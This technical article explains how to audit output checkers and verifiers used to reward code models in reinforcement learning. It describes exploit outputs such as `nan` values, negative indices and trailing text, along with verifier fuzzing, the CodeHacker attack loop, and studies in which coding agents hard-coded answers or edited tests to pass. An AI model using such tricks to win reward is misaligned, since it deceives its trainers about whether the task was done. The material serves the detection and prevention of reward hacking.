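| `nan 3 1 3 4` | reject | accept | lets NaN through a tolerance test |

The draft accepts five of the ten wrong outputs and crashes on a sixth. It accepts the `-2` because Python counts negative indices from the end, so with five rows `-2` means index 3. The checker then adds up the weights of the path 1-3-4.

A wrong output is most useful when it breaks only one rule. The path in `8 3 1 4 2` weighs 8, as claimed, and follows real edges, but it ends at the wrong vertex, 2. If its weight were wrong too, a checker with no test for the last vertex would still reject it, and the audit would not reveal the missing test.

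On this graph, the test outputs for missing edges and repeated vertices also seem to beat the jury's answer of 8, so some checkers would return a judge error for them. The audit should count a judge error here as a failure, because the outputs are wrong.

A complete set would include a few more cases, such as `8 3 2 1 4` to test the first vertex. It should also include a deliberately bad jury answer. If the stored answer is `4 2 1 4` and the program prints `8 3 1 3 4`, the checker should report that the program's answer is better than the jury's.

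An audit needs correct outputs as much as wrong ones. A mistake in a working copy of the documentation for the Kattis problem format shows why. The format has a folder of invalid test inputs, used only to test the input validator. In the example problem, the input is one integer from −32768 to 32766, and the invalid inputs are `32767`, `zero` and `0 0`. The sample Python validator rejects all three. It also rejects every valid input, because its last test refers to `sys.readline`, which doesn't exist, so it crashes before accepting anything. Running it on a single valid input would reveal the bug.

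### Repairing the draft and keeping the cases

Replacing the draft's conversions with the earlier function `read_int` makes the checker reject the empty output, the vertex −2 and `nan`. Checking inside `accept` that the output has ended makes it reject the output with two answers. The last two cases each need a new test, one for missing edges and one for repeated vertices.

After each repair, the auditor should rerun the whole set, including the correct outputs. A repair can easily introduce a false rejection, as happened with the phone-number checker.

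The team then keeps the set as a regression test and reruns it whenever someone changes the checker, its library or the machines it runs on. Each case should record the test input, the jury answer, the submitted output, the expected verdict and the reason. Contest formats already include similar tests. According to Kattis' *Changelog* (2025), the 2025-09 version added support for invalid test data that validators must reject, and Kattis' *Directory structure* describes separate folders for accepted, rejected and wrong-answer programs. Example programs test a checker less precisely than example outputs do, because a wrong program may never print the string that the checker mishandles.

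### Generating more cases

Cases written by hand cover only the flaws that someone thought of. A simple way to get more cases is to damage a correct output, for example by deleting a token, repeating one or changing a number.

Rajan (2026) used this method in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* to test the graders of 40 scientific computing tasks. A program made 780 damaged outputs by scaling the reference solutions' outputs, cutting them short, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values with NaN. Five of the 40 graders accepted damaged outputs that were clearly wrong. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward when all the locations in the table were NaN.

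Language models that attacked the same graders found none of these flaws. Single attempts failed on all five tasks, and an agent with an hour per task failed on the four it finished. The models were looking for shortcuts to a reward, while random damage also changes parts of the output that the grader never reads. An audit can use both methods, since random damage takes almost no resources.

The strict reference checker labels each damaged output as correct or wrong, since damage can turn one correct answer into another. For example, changing the 3 in the path `1 3 4` to a 2 gives the other best path. On a small graph, the checker can list every correct output by brute force. Here there are only two, ignoring differences in white space.

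With such a list, the auditor can try every output of a given kind. If each token is an integer from −5 to 10, there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 outputs with five tokens, and a sound checker accepts exactly two of them. This search would find `8 3 1 -2 4` even if nobody had thought about negative positions. It should take seconds or minutes if the checker is a function the test can call directly. Starting a new process for each output, at 30 milliseconds each, would take almost nine hours. The search doesn't cover longer outputs or tokens such as `nan`, so it doesn't replace handwritten cases.

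Someone should read each kind of disagreement between the two checkers before changing either, because the reference checker can also be wrong. Comparing them won't reveal a mistake that both make, so the reference should share no code with the checker. A brute-force list easily meets this condition.

### Ray's verifier-fuzzing study

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray applied this kind of comparison to small verifiers. He wrote a deliberately buggy verifier and a strict one for each of three kinds of task: arithmetic problems, JSON tool calls, and short Python functions, such as one that reverses a string. For the functions, the wrong answers included programs that hard-coded the visible tests, printed the expected text instead of returning it, or never stopped. Generating many odd inputs like these to find bugs in a program is called fuzzing.

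Each pair of verifiers judged the same cases, with ten different random seeds:

| Task | Wrong cases per seed | Accepted by the buggy verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray also added the repairs one at a time. On the Python functions, the buggy verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the right return value, instead of accepting printed text, reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. Ray then added a check of the function's name and a time limit, which could not reduce the number further. The measured effect of each repair depends on the ones before it, so this result doesn't show that a time limit is useless.

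The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Ray built the strict verifiers and the wrong cases around the same list of bugs. The strict verifiers therefore had a check for each kind of wrong answer. The study also provides little evidence about false rejections of code, because the 100 programs included no correct ones. In a separate test, the strict verifier correctly judged all four correct programs and all 16 wrong ones.

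The comparison of existing tools is more informative. Ray ran two open-source mathematics verifiers on 40 correct and 60 wrong answers:

| | math-verify | SymPy-based verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| All answers accepted | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Answers it could parse | 90 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The ten false acceptances were all answers that mentioned the right value in a sentence but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether that counts as wrong depends on the specification. The stricter verifier accepted fewer answers, but these ten accounted for the whole difference, so the added strictness didn't make it reject any correct answers in this set. It could still do so elsewhere, since it parsed fewer formats and the set contained only 40 correct answers.

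A third tool, the JSON validator jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the test never reached the rules it was meant to test. An audit should therefore count parsing failures separately and include correct outputs in the same format as the wrong ones.

Ray then measured how quickly a search could find an exploit using only the verifier's rewards. With the buggy verifiers, the search found one within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. But it drew from a fixed pool of answer templates, so the result mostly reflects what share of the templates were exploits. If three quarters of a pool are exploits, two random draws will include at least one about 94% of the time.

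In another experiment, a very simple learning method chose among the templates, with the buggy arithmetic verifier's verdicts as its reward. Its final average reward was 0.972, but the strict verifier accepted only 16.9% of its answers. When the strict verifier provided the reward instead, both figures were 90.6%. The experiment is a clean demonstration, but it is at toy scale with no neural network, and it can't be used to predict how often a real policy would find a flaw.

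### Attacks written by a language model

*CodeHacker* automates much of the audit for contest checkers. A language model receives the problem statement and the checker's code and looks for flaws. It then constructs a test input with two outputs:

- a wrong output that resembles a correct one, which the checker should reject;
- an unusual correct output, such as a valid answer that differs from the reference solution's, which the checker should accept.

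If the checker misjudges either output, the model adds the case to its instructions and writes a new checker. The attacks then start again, and the loop ends after a fixed number of failed attacks in a row.

The main danger is a wrong label. If the model labels a wrong output correct, the loop changes a sound checker until it accepts that output. *CodeHacker* uses three safeguards. The attacks use only small inputs, where the right answer is easy to work out. The model must derive the answer step by step. A separate model then reviews the input, the derivation and the output, and the loop changes the checker only if this review succeeds.

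Human experts took over in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where checking an output is itself a difficult algorithmic task. For the benchmark built from these problems, the team also read every checker and input validator the loop had changed.

In the published pseudocode, the model writes a new checker after each successful attack, but the loop doesn't rerun the earlier cases on it. The instructions contain those cases, which should help, but a model can still reintroduce an old flaw while fixing a new one. Rerunning the cases would be useful and take very little compute.

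### Better checkers or better tests?

The team measured the effect of each improvement on 1,000 problems that need a checker. The last column is calculated from the TNR:

| Version | TPR | TNR | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 95.34% | 82.18% | 17.82% |
| with repaired input validators | 95.50% | 82.08% | 17.92% |
| with repaired checkers as well | 96.62% | 84.04% | 15.96% |
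| with new test inputs as well | 96.38% | 96.05% | 3.95% |

The new test inputs raised the TNR by 12 points, while the repaired checkers raised it by only two. This suggests that weak tests let through far more wrong programs than lenient checkers do, at least among programs written by people. The checker repairs also removed about a quarter of the remaining false rejections. Repairing the validators lowered the TNR slightly, but this was an improvement, because some wrong programs had previously failed only on invalid inputs.

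However, the new inputs would probably raise the TNR by less than 12 points on other programs. *CodeHacker* aims its inputs at specific wrong programs that the old tests accepted, and those programs seem to be among the ones used to calculate the TNR.

The comparison is also weak evidence about a policy under training, which can learn to exploit flaws that contestants trigger only by accident. It therefore seems sensible to audit every custom checker first and then put most of the remaining effort into better tests. The audit needs only a few small inputs per problem.

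The team also trained Qwen3-4B on the old and improved versions of the data and tested it on 287 contest problems. The published percentages correspond to 122 problems solved on the first attempt before training, 126 after training on the old version and 134 after training on the improved one. This is encouraging, but the eight-problem difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the checkers from that of the inputs.

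### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the repaired checker makes no false acceptance on 300 new wrong outputs. If it accepted a share p of such outputs, the chance of seeing no error in 300 independent cases would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1\%$$

The limit is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so it falls to about 0.1% with 3,000. Even at 1%, a training step with 512 rollouts would produce about five false acceptances if every rollout printed wrong output of this kind.

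The bound applies only to outputs drawn in the same way as the 300. If the auditor made them all by changing the printed weight, the bound doesn't cover outputs with `nan` or text after the answer. Three hundred versions of one trick are also closer to one test than to 300, because the checker will probably treat them all alike. Cases chosen by hand aren't a random sample, so the auditor can't infer a percentage from them, only that the checker handles those particular tricks.

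Finding no errors across many checkers can also mislead. If a team tests each of 300 generated checkers on one wrong output and sees no errors, the average error rate is probably below 1%. But one of the 300 could still accept every output that ends in extra text, and that one checker is enough for a policy to learn to add extra text.

Exhaustive search gives a stronger guarantee over a narrower range. If the checker accepts exactly the two correct outputs among the 1,048,576 five-token ones, we know without any need for statistics that it makes no error on that graph with those tokens. A different graph could still expose a flaw, such as one with no path between the two vertices, if the problem allowed such graphs.

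### Checking the audit's own findings

An audit's result also depends on the strength of the attacking model. Rajan audited tests from SWE-bench Verified, part of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, by having a language model try to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the tests for 28 or 29 tasks did so in each of three runs. These flaws are in test suites, but an output checker that withstands a weak attacker could likewise fail against a stronger one.

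The first version of Rajan's audit reported 14 vulnerable tasks instead of 11 because the attacker's supposed exploits on the other three were correct fixes. The attacker had seen the first part of the reference fix and been told not to copy it. When Rajan withheld the reference, 28 of 91 passing "exploits" matched it. A patch that passes the tests is an exploit only if it is also wrong, and an auditor who doesn't check for this will try to fix tests that were sound.

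The attempted repairs were even less reliable. Language models wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix, so adding those 65 would have caused false rejections. In one run, another model judging the new tests reported that they had fixed seven of eight vulnerable tasks. Rajan ran the tests on both the reference fix and the exploits and found that only one task was fixed.

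Two bugs in Rajan's own code also went unnoticed at first. One part of the audit looked up exploits by their position in a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it used were the wrong ones. A second script silently dropped the parts of a patch that failed to apply and ran the tests anyway.

Output checkers are easier to audit than software patches, because the reference can often prove that a small output is wrong. The same precautions still apply:

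- Confirm that each supposed exploit is wrong, by brute force or against the specification.
- Run the repaired checker on the jury answer and the exploit, and call the flaw fixed only if it accepts the first and rejects the second.
- Store the full text of each case, so that a later run can't replace it.
- Stop with an error if a case is missing or incomplete.

### Checking rewarded programs during training

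An audit before training can't anticipate everything the policy will print, so the team should keep regrading programs that earned a reward. Rejected programs matter less because they can't contain a false acceptance. Suppose a step has 512 rollouts and the checker accepts a tenth of them. Regrading those 51 programs' outputs with the strict reference checker takes about 1,300 runs, compared with 12,800 for the original judging. If the reference checker is too slow for that, the next best option is to regrade a random sample.

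A random sample of 200 rewarded programs has an 87% chance of containing at least one exploit if 1% of them are exploits, but only an 18% chance if 0.1% are. Auditors should therefore pick some of the programs they review because they look suspicious. Signs of a possible exploit include a sudden jump in the pass rate on one problem, a program that prints the same text on every test, and a program that is far shorter than other accepted solutions.

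Other detectors can help when no strict checker is available. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three on coding agents that could read and edit their own tests. The agents worked on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, and people reviewed the solutions that any detector had flagged.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one: 7 were hacks, 3 used shortcuts that don't work in general, and 4 were honest attempts |
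| Detecting changes to test files | 6 changes: 1 counted as a hack, and 5 were deletions after the program had already passed |
| GPT-5 reading each program | 3 false alarms among 308 programs, and 2 of 12 hacks missed |

The model judge did best, though 12 hacks are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. Gabor and colleagues didn't review every program that all the detectors had passed, so there may have been more hacks. The held-out tests missed three programs that used shortcuts, because the shortcuts happened to work on those tests too.

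If a lenient output checker accepts `nan`, a program that prints `nan` also passes any held-out tests that the same checker judges. Monitoring the test files doesn't catch the program either, because it never touches the judging system. A model that reads the program is more likely to catch it, since code that prints `nan` without attempting the problem looks odd. A flag from that model should lead to a closer look but not become part of the reward, or the policy may learn to write programs that fool the model.

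The same benchmark also shows how strict judging can encourage cheating. In nine of the problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. In one, any pair (A, 1) with positive A was a correct output for the input 1, but the tests accepted only (20250126, 1). The three commercial agents hard-coded expected answers in nine of 27 attempts at such problems, compared with four of 435 attempts at the others. Hiding the tests from an agent makes this copying harder.

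### Rewards already paid

When regrading finds an exploit, the team should pause updates on the affected problems and repair the checker. The new case should go into that checker's regression set and those of other checkers built from the same template, since they may have the same flaw. Repairing the checker doesn't undo the updates to the policy's weights that rewarded the exploit.

If the team has saved the submitted outputs, it can regrade them with the repaired checker and find the step at which the exploit was first rewarded. The safest remedy is to resume training from a copy of the policy saved before that step. The team loses any training done after that copy was saved, which is a reason to regrade often.

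Continuing from the current policy takes less compute and may be enough if the exploit is still rare and appears on problems that the policy can sometimes solve. On those problems, the repaired checker rejects the exploit and accepts correct programs, so GRPO makes the exploit less likely. If the policy never solves a problem, every program in the group gets zero reward, so GRPO has no signal to discourage the exploit.

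Scoring the known exploit below an ordinary wrong answer can restore that push. If the exploit earns −1 and an ordinary wrong answer earns 0, a group with seven exploits and one honest failure gives the honest attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each exploit −0.38. The penalty has no effect when all eight programs use the exploit. It should depend on an exact test, such as finding `nan` where the problem asks for an integer, because a vague test could punish honest mistakes.

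Rewarded programs often end up in other training sets as well, where the remedy is simpler. A team that keeps its training examples can delete the wrong ones and fine-tune again from the original model, which removes their influence completely. Rajan examined the data used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, which contained only attempts that had passed their tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 169 behaved differently on a case described in the task, and a language model judged 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong. Two reviews by different models put the share at 6.4% if both had to judge a patch wrong, and 10.5% if only one did. No person labelled the cases, and Rajan didn't retrain the model without the wrong patches, so their effect on it is unknown.
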